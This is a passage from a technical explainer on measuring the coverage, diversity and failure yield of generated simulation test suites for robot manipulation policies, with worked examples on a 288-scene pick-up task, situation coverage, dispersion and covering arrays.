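# Measuring the coverage and diversity of generated robot test suites

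## What a generated test suite is and what can be measured about it

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's observations into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple", and output motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, writes a policy as π(A | o), where o combines the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and A is a short sequence of future actions.

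Trials on real hardware are slow. According to *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a framework from Holiday Robotics for simulating factory work, each trial takes up robot time and an operator's attention, somebody has to reset the scene, and a failure can damage the robot or its surroundings. So developers also test in simulators, on a set of starting situations known as a test suite. People used to lay these situations out by hand, but now they are often produced by a generator, which can be a language model, a random sampler or a search algorithm. *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of more than 100,000 scenarios, mass-produced with the help of a language model, and *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) turns one real video into an unlimited number of variants. The number of scenarios alone doesn't show whether the policy has been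 tested on every situation it could face.

### From generator to verdict

*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that covers every stage from the task description to the evaluation. A user types a task, such as finding a piece of fruit and putting it on the table, and a language model writes several different room descriptions in which that task makes sense. For each description, one AI agent proposes objects, a second criticises, and a third decides when to stop. Together they produce a scene, which is a full starting configuration with every object's shape, mass and position. A physics step then pushes overlapping objects apart and lets unstable ones settle. The policy runs in the scene, and an evaluator agent decides whether it completed the task.

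A rollout is one run of a policy in a simulated scene. In the notation of *HolidayFactory 1.0*, the simulator has a state x(t) at step t and computes an observation o(t) from it. The policy maps the task and the observations so far to an action u(t). The simulator then uses its physics to compute the next state, x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)), and the loop repeats until the task ends or time runs out. Policies can behave randomly, so a policy may pass on one rollout and fail on the next in the same scene. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs four rollouts per scene and uses the share that fail.

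The oracle is whatever decides whether a rollout passes or fails. The simplest kind is a fixed rule. In the pick-up task in *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), a rollout passes if the robot has grasped the target object and lifted it. For open-ended tasks, developers often use a model as the oracle, and its accuracy varies a good deal. The evaluator in SceneSmith, which can query object positions as well as process images, agreed with human labels on 299 of 300 judgments. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a harder setting, in which GPT-5 received only the instruction and 32 video frames. It matched the human verdict on 78 of 100 real-robot clips, wrongly passing 5 of the 50 failures and wrongly failing 17 of the 50 successes.

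The second kind of error makes real failures harder to find. Suppose a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 rollouts and the same error rates apply. The judge flags 45 of the 50 real failures, along with 323 successes, so about seven in eight flagged rollouts are actually successes. Errors can also inflate a policy's score. In one simulated environment of *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a model judge scored the policy Octo well above the other policies because Octo slowly lowered its arm onto the workbench and did little else.

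### A pick-up task with 288 scenes

In one example, small enough to count by hand, a robot arm has to grasp a named object on a table and lift it. Five factors vary from scene to scene.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Object | can, bottle, apple, sponge | 4 |
| Position zone | near left, near right, far left, far right | 4 |
| Lighting | dim, normal, bright | 3 |
| Camera | default, shifted, raised | 3 |
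| Clutter | clear table, crowded table | 2 |

The instruction only names the object, so it adds no sixth factor, and the suite has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 288 possible scenes. These factors are ordinary, but having so few scenes is not. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, also treats camera and lighting as variations that the tester sets after fixing the objects and the task. Zhao and colleagues vary 25 continuous numbers, including object coordinates, camera pose and table colour, so nobody can list all the resulting scenes. Even in the small task, "far left" covers infinitely many exact positions.

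### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 scenes for this task, all with normal light, the default camera and a clear table. Only 16 of the 288 combinations can then occur, each about 625 times. A policy that handles those 16 scores 100%, even though the other 272 are untested. Another 10,000 scenes from the same generator would narrow the error bar on the success rate but would still test none of the other 272.

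Something similar has happened with LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that VLA papers report most. Kadam and Parsa review two suites that perturb its scenes. In one, OpenVLA and π0, which both score above 90% on the standard version, dropped to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. In the other, changing the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. The original scores were correct for the narrow set of scenes they came from.

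A success rate also moves with the way somebody picked the scenes. Kanwal and colleagues ran the VLA GR00T-N1.6 on one pick-up task and got 64.4% success in random scenes, against 34.7% in scenes chosen by an algorithm that learns where the policy tends to fail. Neither figure is *the* success rate of GR00T-N1.6. Each belongs to a policy and a suite together. The same goes for the 16% that Pfaff and colleagues report for a simple pick-and-place policy over 100 generated scenes, against 12% for a version they had deliberately degraded. (They take the gap as a sign that their pipeline can tell policies apart, but four scenes in a hundred are too few to rule out chance.)

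Yin and colleagues found that simulated scores tracked real-world scores closely across 16 model configurations, with an R² of 0.931. This is good evidence for trusting the simulated scores on the tasks they compared, but it has no bearing on scenes that nobody simulated.

### Four spaces in which a suite can be broad or narrow

The pipeline produces descriptions of tasks and rooms, then scenes built from them, then the policy's behaviour in those scenes, and finally the failures. A suite can be broad or narrow at each stage. Different inputs to a stage can lead to the same output, so variety at one stage may be lost at the next.

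A generator may well build the same scene from different descriptions, such as "a tidy counter with a soda can" and "a clean worktop holding one canned drink". *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) compared three generators of driving collision tests, including ChatScene, which turns natural-language descriptions into simulator scripts. The paper explains a pattern in its results by suggesting that ChatScene's varied language often compiled to similar manoeuvres, though it did not measure this separately. This is still a reason for caution about *ReGen* (2025), which quantifies the diversity of its simulations with text metrics. It uses the similarity of text embeddings and Self-BLEU, a score for how much wording the texts share.

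Yin and colleagues perturbed a pick-and-place task in five ways and scored four VLAs from 0 to 1. New backgrounds and lighting changed no model's score by more than 0.041, while a new starting pose for the robot lowered scores by up to 0.258. A suite with a thousand backgrounds would therefore look broad by any measure computed from its images, but the policies would probably behave much the same throughout. These scores are averages, though, and an unchanged average can hide changed movements. Kadam and Parsa mention that many of the models in one perturbed version of LIBERO largely ignore the instruction, so rewording it is unlikely to change what the arm does.

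Kanwal and colleagues divide the table into regions and compute the share in which their suite has placed the target object. They call this trajectory coverage and treat it as a sign of varied behaviour, which is reasonable up to a point, since the arm has to travel to wherever the object lies. On GR00T-N1.6, random scenes and one version of their guided search both covered about 86% of the regions. That version raised the failure rate from 35.6% to 65.3%, but the share of the seven objects with at least one failure fell from 95.7% to 84.8%. Another version produced failures on 97.1% of objects at a failure rate of 62.8%, so the drop came from how the first version chose its scenes.

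Some researchers already analyze the spaces separately. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), a study of testing for reinforcement learning agents, clusters the starting configurations that led to failure and, separately, the paths the agents took when they failed.

### Coverage, diversity and failure yield

Three kinds of quantity apply to these spaces, and each needs something different before anyone can compute it.

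Coverage is the share of a stated reference set that the suite touches at least once, and it depends heavily on which reference set the tester picks. The suite with normal light, default camera and clear table covers all the objects and all the position zones, but only one of the three lighting values and 16 of the 288 full combinations (5.6%). T-way coverage, which counts combinations of any two or three factors at a time, lies between counting single values and counting full combinations.

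Diversity is how different the members of a suite are from one another. Measuring it requires a distance between members but no reference set, so it works even when nobody can list the whole space. No diversity value means full coverage, so a diversity of 0.7 doesn't show how much of the space the suite misses. For the pick-up task, a simple distance between two scenes is the share of the five factors on which they differ, and the suite's diversity is the average over all pairs. Zhao and colleagues instead take the first camera image of each scene, use the vision network DINOv2 to convert it into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the image), and average the distances between embeddings. Ghazal and colleagues reduce each driving scenario to a set of entries for vehicle, time step, position and speed band. The distance between two scenarios is one minus the number of entries they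 share divided by the number that appear in either.

Failure yield is the number of failures a suite produces for a given budget. Measuring it requires an oracle and a rule for which failures count. Zhao and colleagues count a scene only if some of its four rollouts fail and at least one succeeds, because a success shows that the task can be done there. When they sampled all 25 parameters uniformly over their valid ranges, the scenes were varied but the policies failed in them almost every time, so the sampler would have scored very well on raw failures. After 3,200 rollouts, however, it had found, on average over three trials, no qualifying scenes for the model π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

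Two suites of 16 scenes show how the quantities can differ from one another. Suite A is the narrow suite described above, which contains every pairing of object and zone and keeps the other three factors fixed. Suite B has the same 16 pairings but varies lighting, camera and clutter as evenly as possible. In this example, the policy fails whenever the light is dim and the camera is shifted, which happens in 32 of the 288 scenes.

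| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 288 combinations | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Diversity (mean share of factors that differ) | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Failing scenes found | 0 | 1 or 2 |

The 0.32 is the mean over the 120 pairs of scenes in suite A. Of these, 48 pairs differ in one of the five factors and 72 differ in two, so the mean is (48 × 0.2 + 72 × 0.4) / 120. The two suites have the same coverage here but different diversity. A different fault would reverse their ranking. If the policy fails only with the sponge at the far left, in normal light, with the default camera and a clear table, suite A is certain to find the fault. Suite B contains that sponge position once, under one of 18 possible settings of the other factors, so it will probably miss the fault.

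A generator can produce fewer distinct failures because it causes fewer collisions, even if it rarely repeats one. In one of their two setups, Ghazal and colleagues report almost equal scenario diversity for their own generator and ChatScene (0.539 and 0.522), but 404.7 distinct failures per run for theirs and 199.2 for ChatScene. They conclude that ChatScene collapses onto fewer collision outcomes, but their other figures show a difference in yield. ChatScene caused a collision in 52.4% of its scenarios and produced 0.519 distinct failures per scenario, so about 99% of its collisions were distinct, as were about 99% of those from their own generator. PAFOT, a genetic algorithm, did repeat itself. It caused a collision in 77.7% of its scenarios but produced 0.501 distinct failures per scenario, so roughly a third of its collisions were repeats.

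None of these quantities takes account of whether a failure matters. In driving, the safety standard SOTIF aims for all relevant scenarios to be tested, above all the critical ones, but Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, still call identifying and adequately covering them a major challenge. A developer with 10,000 generated scenes for a robot arm has the same problem. Coverage and diversity often take little compute to measure, sometimes before a single rollout, but the developer wants to know whether the suite has reached the failures that matter. The central question is which of these measures, if any, can be used to determine this.

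## Coverage of a situation space divided into cells

The 288 combinations of the pick-up task are cells, the boxes into which a tester has divided the space of possible situations. Cell coverage is the share of valid cells that contain at least one scene from the suite:

coverage = (valid cells with at least one scene) / (all valid cells)

*RoboVAST* (2026), a framework for testing robots in simulation, defines coverage as the number of valid scenarios in the suite divided by the number of valid scenarios that exist. Continuous quantities such as position may first have to be reduced to a finite set of values. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) uses factors that are already discrete. It describes a vehicle's surroundings with four yes/no questions: whether the vehicle must pass through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another robot is present.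 These give 2⁴ = 16 cells, so a suite that visits 12 of them has a coverage of 75%.

### Situation coverage

For robots, the idea goes back to *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015). Software testers already measured coverage of the code, for example by checking whether every line runs in at least one test. Alexander and colleagues argued that this can miss whatever the programmers left out. Suppose a delivery robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests in all three kinds of weather run all of that code, but none involves snow, which the software has no code for.

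Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that the tests check, so it also misses snow if nobody wrote a requirement about it. Scenario coverage is the share of a predefined set of storylines, such as a lane change, that the tests run. Alexander and colleagues expected such sets to be small and narrowly explored, whereas a robot often gets into trouble after leaving the expected course. To measure situation coverage, the tester lists what the outside world can contain (terrain, weather, other road users), combines the items, and counts how many combinations the tests have included.

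They also hoped this would avoid blind spots that testers share with programmers, because a generator filling in a grid will produce combinations nobody had thought of. That is plausible, but the generator can't add anything missing from the grid. If snow isn't on the list of weather types, a suite can reach 100% situation coverage without it.

Situation coverage was slow to spread. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 26 papers published up to August 2019 and found that 12 used requirements coverage, 8 scenario coverage and 6 situation coverage. Situation and scenario coverage can overlap in practice. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, measured both on the same simulated road and concluded that the scenario figures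 added no information.

Alexander and colleagues work through an example with a self-driving car. Roads can enter a junction from the north, east, south or west, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes, counting every choice of at least one road. There are four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians. If the car only has to encounter every shape and every kind of road user, the tester has 15 + 4 = 19 cells to cover. If it has to encounter every kind of road user at every shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60. They add that real use would need at least 8 directions and possibly 16. Covering every kind of road user at every shape would then take 1,020 cells with 8 directions and 262,140 with 16.

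The tester also has to decide when a cell counts as covered. Ahead-of-run coverage uses only the starting configuration, so a lorry and a T-junction somewhere on the same map are enough. In-run coverage requires the car to meet a lorry at a T-junction. It is more informative, but it depends on how the rollout goes and when it ends. Franco-Vivo stopped each test as soon as a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, those with better decision-making produced lower situation coverage, apparently because they created these encounters sooner, which ended the tests earlier. Choosing pedestrians by coverage alone would therefore have favoured the ones that were worse at challenging the car.

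### The uniformity premise

Counting a cell as covered after one scene makes sense only if the policy behaves the same way throughout the cell, or at least fails in the same way. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis and say that a coverage measure is of little value without some reason to believe the hypothesis. The reason could be past experience of what has caused trouble for similar robots, an abstract model of how the robot works, or a systematic refinement of a description of its environment.

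Their own example shows how the premise can fail. A car that doesn't allow for the length of a lorry may turn across its path, but only if the two vehicles approach from particular directions at particular times. The 60 boxes record the junction's shape and the kind of road user, but not direction or timing. A suite can therefore cover all 60 boxes without ever producing the dangerous encounter.

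If the policy fails in a tenth of a cell's scenes, one random scene from that cell misses the failure 90% of the time. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a tester might want ten different runs in each cell, but ten random scenes would still miss the failure about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 scenes to bring the chance below 5%. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, also count how often each situation has come up, which at least shows which cells have been tested with only one scene.

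Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use a model from software reliability to make a similar point in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. A test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. They compare covering a cell to meeting only the first of these conditions.

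The evidence so far gives little reason to assume that a robot behaves uniformly within a cell. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* that visiting every cell did not exhaust a surgical robot's behaviour within the cells. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* reports that situation coverage was only very slightly better than random generation at finding seeded faults.

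### Choosing the variables, the cell widths and the valid cells

A coverage figure depends first on which variables define the grid. Suite A, whose 16 scenes pair every object with every position zone and keep the other factors fixed, can score anything from 100% to 5.6%:

| Variables in the grid | Cells | Coverage of suite A |
|---|---|---|
| Object, zone | 16 | 100% |
| Object, zone, lighting | 48 | 33.3% |
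| Object, zone, lighting, camera | 144 | 11.1% |
| Object, zone, lighting, camera, clutter | 288 | 5.6% |

Each new variable multiplies the number of cells by the number of values it can take. Even splitting the range of each of Zhao and colleagues' 25 continuous numbers in half would produce a grid of 2²⁵ cells (about 33.6 million), and 10,000 scenes could visit at most 0.03% of them.

The width of the cells matters as much. If the tester replaces the four position zones with 100 small squares, the 288 cells become 7,200 and suite A covers at most 0.2%. Halving the cell width along each of d continuous variables multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ. Narrow cells make the uniformity premise easier to believe, because the scenes in them are more alike, but they also leave too many cells to cover them all. Stefani and colleagues set the widths according to how critical each variable is, which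 is sensible but requires someone to decide what counts as critical.

In the case study by Stefani and colleagues, only five variables produce more cells than the available data could cover. The system under test, VerticalCAS, advises pilots on how to avoid a collision with another aircraft. The grid has 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time to closest approach and 9 for the previous advice, which multiply to about 55.3 million cells. Even if every row fell in a different cell, the 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations would cover only 3.6% of the grid. *WM-Cov* (2026), on simulated driving, avoids the full grid by measuring coverage of each variable separately and of selected pairs.

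Finally, the tester has to decide which cells are feasible. Suppose that, in the pick-up task, the crowded table leaves no room for a target object in the far-right zone. This rules out 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells, one for each combination of object, lighting and camera, and leaves 252. A suite that visits 240 of the feasible cells then has a coverage of 95.2%. If the tester keeps the infeasible cells in the denominator, the suite's coverage falls to 83.3%, and no suite can exceed 87.5%.

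Removing cells is risky because removed cells no longer have to be tested. A tester who removes the cells where the policy always fails, on the grounds that they are unreasonably hard, raises the coverage and hides those failures. Stefani and colleagues keep a combination unless they can show that it is infeasible or not critical. For example, they exclude cases where two aircraft are too far apart in altitude to collide in the short time left before closest approach. Such exclusions cut their verification space by roughly 60%.

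The denominator of the coverage percentage matters in practice because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires applicants to show that tests cover the whole range of conditions in which an AI component is meant to operate, so anything below 100% counts as incomplete. The method also lists the cells that no test has visited, which engineers can turn into new scenarios. This list is probably more useful to a developer than the percentage.

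### What random scenes cover by chance

Any large suite covers a good deal by luck, so a coverage figure needs a baseline. Take N equally likely cells and n independent random scenes. One scene misses a particular cell with probability 1 − 1/N, and all n scenes miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. The expected share of cells with at least one scene is therefore

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

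When there are as many random scenes as cells, they cover about 63% of any large grid on average. For the 288 cells of the pick-up task, 1,000 random scenes would cover about 97%, leaving roughly nine cells empty. Filling all 288 takes about 1,800 random scenes on average, whereas a tester who lists the cells and builds one scene for each needs 288.

Real generators rarely sample all cells equally often. If a generator uses normal light for 90% of its scenes, dim light for 5% and bright light for 5%, and is otherwise uniform, 1,000 scenes cover nearly all the cells with normal light but only about 41% of the dim and bright ones. Total coverage drops from 97% to about 60%. Among generators that draw each scene independently, the uniform one has the highest expected coverage, so a result well below the formula's value suggests that the generator samples some cells more often than others. A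 result that matches the formula shows that the generator sampled these variables evenly, which a tester using a uniform sampler already knew.

### Full coverage in VLATest

In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) randomly generated 1,000 scenes for each of four manipulation tasks and ran seven VLAs on them. They knew of no coverage measure for VLAs or robot manipulation, so they borrowed trajectory coverage from research on self-driving cars.

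Wang and colleagues took this measure from *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which uses coverage to guide the automatic generation of driving scenes. Like Kanwal and colleagues, they computed it from the positions of the target object in the scenes. Despite its name, the measure does not use the path of the arm, so they could compute it before any robot moved.

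Their coverage figures closely match the formula for 100 equal cells:

| Scenes | Expected with 100 cells | Wang and colleagues, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues do not state the size of their grid, so 100 cells is an inference, but their results make a very different size unlikely. The pick-up task has one target object per scene, so ten scenes can fill at most ten cells. Coverage of 0.09 after ten scenes therefore means the grid has at most 117 cells. With only 80 cells, 100 random scenes would have covered about 72% on average, but coverage for that task was 64%. A ten-by-ten grid would fit these results well.

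Wang and colleagues concluded from the full coverage that their scenes were "sufficient". Full coverage shows only that, in each task, a target object lay at least once in every region of the desk, where each region is about a hundredth of the surface. Random placement on a grid of this size would give the same result more than 99% of the time, whichever policy was under test. The coverage figure also ignores which object lay in each region. They drew from 18 objects, so a grid that combined object and region would have 1,800 cells. If each object was equally likely, the 1,000 pick-up scenes would cover about 43% of those cells.

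All these scenes used the default lighting and camera. Later in the same paper, Wang and colleagues repeated each of the 1,434 runs in which a policy had succeeded three times with brighter or dimmer light. On average, only 61.3% still succeeded. When they instead turned the camera by up to 5 degrees and moved it by up to 5 centimetres, 34.0% succeeded. A suite with a coverage of 1.00 had missed all these failures, because neither lighting nor camera pose was a variable in the grid.

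Wang and colleagues concede that trajectory coverage may not be the best measure of sufficiency and call it a pragmatic choice. There was no established alternative, and *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) still describes defining meaningful coverage for robots and similar systems as a challenge. Their measure works well for checking that the random sampler left no gap in the middle of the desk.

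### Measuring gaps without cells

When the variables are continuous, a tester can also measure the gaps between tests directly. Stefani and colleagues discuss several ways to do this. One is to draw the smallest convex shape around all the tests, but this ignores any holes inside the shape. Another is to put a sphere around each test and add up the space the spheres fill, but the result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%. Density estimates show where tests are sparse and scale better to many variables.

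Two older measures from mathematics, dispersion and star discrepancy, avoid both the cells and the radius. Dispersion is the distance from the most isolated point in the space to its nearest test. For a set of tests P in a space X,

dispersion = max over x in X of (min over p in P of the distance between x and p)

For star discrepancy, the tester first rescales every variable to run from 0 to 1. Each box with one corner at the origin should then contain a share of the tests equal to its volume. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a box's share of the tests and its volume, over all such boxes. Lower values are better for both measures.

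Both are easy to compute by hand in one dimension. Suppose an object can lie anywhere along a 100 cm table edge, and the tester divides the edge into four 25 cm cells. The three suites below all have 100% cell coverage.

| Positions tested (cm) | Dispersion | Star discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5, 37.5, 62.5, 87.5 | 12.5 cm | 0.125 |
| 24, 26, 74, 76 | 24 cm | 0.24 |
| 12.5 (thirteen times), 37.5, 62.5, 87.5 | 12.5 cm | 0.69 |

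The second suite has a test in every cell but leaves a gap of 48 cm in the middle. The point at 50 cm is 24 cm from the nearest test, which gives the dispersion. If the policy fails everywhere between 30 and 70 cm, this suite misses the failure completely. The first suite can't miss it, because any failing stretch longer than twice the dispersion, here 25 cm, must contain a test. (This assumes that the policy fails every time within that stretch.)

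The third suite has the same dispersion as the first, since repeating a test creates no new gap. Its star discrepancy is high because 13 of its 16 tests lie in the first 12.5% of the edge. If the policy fails only in the first 20 cm, it fails on 20% of the edge but in 81% of the tests. Dispersion is therefore the better guide to whether a suite could have missed a large failing region, while star discrepancy is the better guide to whether its failure rate is representative of the whole space.

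With both measures, the tester still has to make choices. Computing a distance between scenes requires deciding how many degrees of camera rotation equal a centimetre of object position, and there is no obvious distance between a sponge and an apple. Infeasible regions are again a problem, because standard star discrepancy assumes that the whole box is valid.

Having many variables is as much of a problem for dispersion as it is for cells. Suppose the 25 numbers that Zhao and colleagues vary are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two scenes is their largest difference on any one number. A single scene in the centre then has a dispersion of 0.5. With 10,000 scenes and a dispersion of r, cubes of side 2r around the scenes must fill the whole space, so 10,000 × (2r)²⁵ has to be at least 1 and r at least 0.35. Wherever a generator places its 10,000 scenes, some situation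 will differ from each of them on at least one variable by more than a third of its range.

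## Coverage of factor combinations

Ten thousand scenes can't come close to every situation when 25 factors vary, but if each factor has only a few values, a few dozen scenes can include every combination of any two. T-way coverage measures how far a suite gets towards this. It is the share of all value combinations of any t factors that appear in at least one scene:

t-way coverage = (t-way value combinations in at least one scene) / (all possible t-way value combinations)

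With n factors of v values each, the denominator is C(n, t) × vᵗ, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of n. In the pick-up task, the factors have different numbers of values, so the tester adds up the combinations for each pair of factors. Object and position zone give 4 × 4 = 16 value pairs, object and lighting give 4 × 3 = 12, and all ten pairs of factors give 101. Counting three factors at a time gives 314 triples. With t = 5, t-way coverage is the coverage of the 288 cells.

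### Sixteen scenes that contain every pair

A covering array is a set of tests that contains every t-way combination at least once. It can be small because each scene contains many combinations at once. In the pick-up task, every scene contains ten value pairs, one for each pair of factors. Covering all the pairs takes at least 16 scenes, since object and zone alone form 16 pairs and a scene can contain only one of them. Sixteen are also enough. Each entry below gives the lighting, camera and clutter of one scene:

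| | Near left | Near right | Far left | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | dim, default, clear | normal, raised, crowded | bright, default, clear | normal, shifted, crowded |
| Bottle | normal, shifted, clear | dim, default, crowded | normal, raised, clear | bright, default, crowded |
| Apple | bright, raised, crowded | normal, default, clear | dim, shifted, crowded | normal, default, clear |
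| Sponge | normal, default, crowded | bright, shifted, clear | normal, default, crowded | dim, raised, clear |

Suite A, which keeps the lighting, camera and clutter fixed, also has 16 scenes and the same cell coverage. Its pair coverage is much lower:

| | Suite A | 16 random scenes (average) | Covering array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (101) | 43% | 79% | 100% |
| Triples (314) | 23% | 40% | 47% |
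| Full combinations (288) | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.6% |

If the policy fails whenever the light is dim and the camera is shifted, the covering array will find the fault, here in the scene with the apple at the far left. But the array guarantees coverage only of pairs. Its sixteen scenes contain at most 16 × 10 = 160 of the 314 triples. Suppose the policy fails only with one particular object, in one zone, under one kind of light. There are 48 such triples and the array contains 16 of them, so the chance that it includes the failing one is 1/3. Sixteen random scenes would include it about 29% of the time (1 − (47/48)¹⁶), so the covering array is only slightly more likely to find this fault.

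Design also matters less when scenes are easy to generate. A hundred uniformly random scenes contain all 101 pairs about 97% of the time. So, as with cells, a suite of thousands will usually cover the pairs by chance, unless its generator is heavily skewed towards certain values.

Covering arrays save the most tests when there are many factors. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012) report in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that fewer than 27 tests can cover every pair of values in any problem with fewer than 60 three-valued factors. If a tester divided each of the 25 numbers that Zhao and colleagues vary into three ranges, the full grid would have about 847 billion cells, but fewer than 27 scenes could contain every pair of ranges.

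Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also define a stricter measure, the share of factor pairs for which *every* value pair appears. Suite A scores only 10%, because it completely covers just one of the ten factor pairs, object and zone. They also report the coverage of the worst-covered factor pair. For suite A, that pair is lighting and camera, for which it contains one of nine value pairs. This worst-case figure is probably the most useful, since developers can use it to decide which scenes to add.

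### Impossible combinations

As with cells, the denominator should include only feasible combinations. If a crowded table again has no room in the far-right zone, one value pair is impossible, and so are the ten triples that contain it. This leaves 100 pairs and 304 triples.

The impossible pair appears in two scenes of the array above, one with the can and one with the bottle. Deleting those scenes would also remove six feasible pairs that appear nowhere else, such as the can with a shifted camera. Changing both scenes to a clear table keeps all 100 feasible pairs. Software that builds covering arrays therefore has to account for the constraints while choosing the scenes. The result is a constrained covering array, in which every scene is feasible and every feasible combination appears.

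### The evidence from software

The reason for stopping at two or three factors comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), another NIST publication, cites studies which found that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. This makes sense for code that people write. A faulty line might run only when two conditions are met, such as low pressure and an open valve, but programmers seldom write a line that depends on six. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei recommend anything from 2-way to 6-way testing, depending on the budget and how critical the software is.

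Engineers' own test suites often fall short of this. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker mention an analysis of tests handwritten by engineers at the train manufacturer Bombardier Transportation. On average, these covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations. Even a set of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software fully covered only 82% of the pairs of variables.

There is also some evidence that simpler methods do just as well. In base-choice testing, the tester starts from a default test and changes one factor at a time. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a study of five programs with 128 seeded faults, in which this method found as many faults as pairwise arrays while using fewer tests. They offer a partial explanation. When every factor has v values, changing one factor at a time covers this share of the t-way combinations:

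base-choice coverage = (1 + t(v − 1)) / vᵗ

Base-choice testing covers 75% of value pairs when each factor has two values, however many factors there are. The share drops to 56% with three values per factor and 44% with four. In the pick-up task, base-choice testing uses 12 scenes to cover 54 of the 101 pairs. In each of the 47 missing pairs, both factors differ from their defaults.

### Which factors robot benchmarks vary

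Most robot benchmarks also change one factor at a time. An early example is *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which applies 14 factors to 20 simulated tasks. The factors include object colour, texture and size, lighting, camera pose, distractor objects, friction and mass. Some factors don't apply to every task. For instance, the tester can't change the colour of a receiving object when the task is to open a drawer, because that task has no receiving object.

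Pumacay and colleagues tested each factor separately and then all of them together. They report that success fell by 30–50% under single factors and by at least 75% when all the factors changed at once. For one policy, PerAct, success fell from 34.5% to 6.4%. Fourteen independent factors that each removed about 11% of the remaining successes would produce the same drop, so it isn't strong evidence that the factors interact. They tested only three combinations of some but not all factors, on a single task, to compare simulated scenes with real ones, so the results can't show which combinations caused the drop.

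*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller list of what a tester might vary. It defines a factor as a group of changes that affect a task in a common way, so every change in brightness belongs to the factor "lighting". It groups factors into 22 axes by whether they affect the image, the instruction, the required movement, or some mixture. For example, a new table colour affects only the image, while moving the object affects both the image and the required movement.

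A comparison of earlier benchmarks shows large gaps in coverage. The Colosseum varies appearance and some physical properties but never the instruction. VLABench varies the instruction in many ways but not the lighting, background or camera. A developer who runs both tests many individual factors, but never tests a reworded instruction and a new camera angle in the same scene.

Gao and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to "atomic" changes. They exclude going from "pick up plate" to "push the cup", for example, because both the object and the action change. This keeps the causes of failure separate, and on real robots it also keeps the cost down. Even so, their main benchmark needed 885 trials, five for each of three policies in 59 conditions. (*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses a statistical model to choose which factor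 combinations to try next.)

In the same study, policies that did well on one purely visual axis tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.84. The average correlation was only −0.07 between purely semantic axes, which concern the meaning of the instruction. A policy's ability to cope with a typo therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether it understands "the orange object". Merging all language changes into a single factor would hide such differences. However, the comparison covers only a few policies.

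Simulation makes it much easier to change several factors together, yet *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also changes one factor at a time. This benchmark, one of the two perturbed versions of LIBERO that Kadam and Parsa review, contains 10,030 tasks spread over seven factors: object layout, camera, the robot's starting pose, instruction, lighting, background and image noise. If each factor counts as either changed or unchanged, the benchmark covers 63 of the 84 value pairs, or 75%. It misses the 21 pairs in which two factors change together, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not cover them. Developers still report their results by single factor. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, gives one success rate for each of the seven factors and a total.

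### Interactions in learned policies

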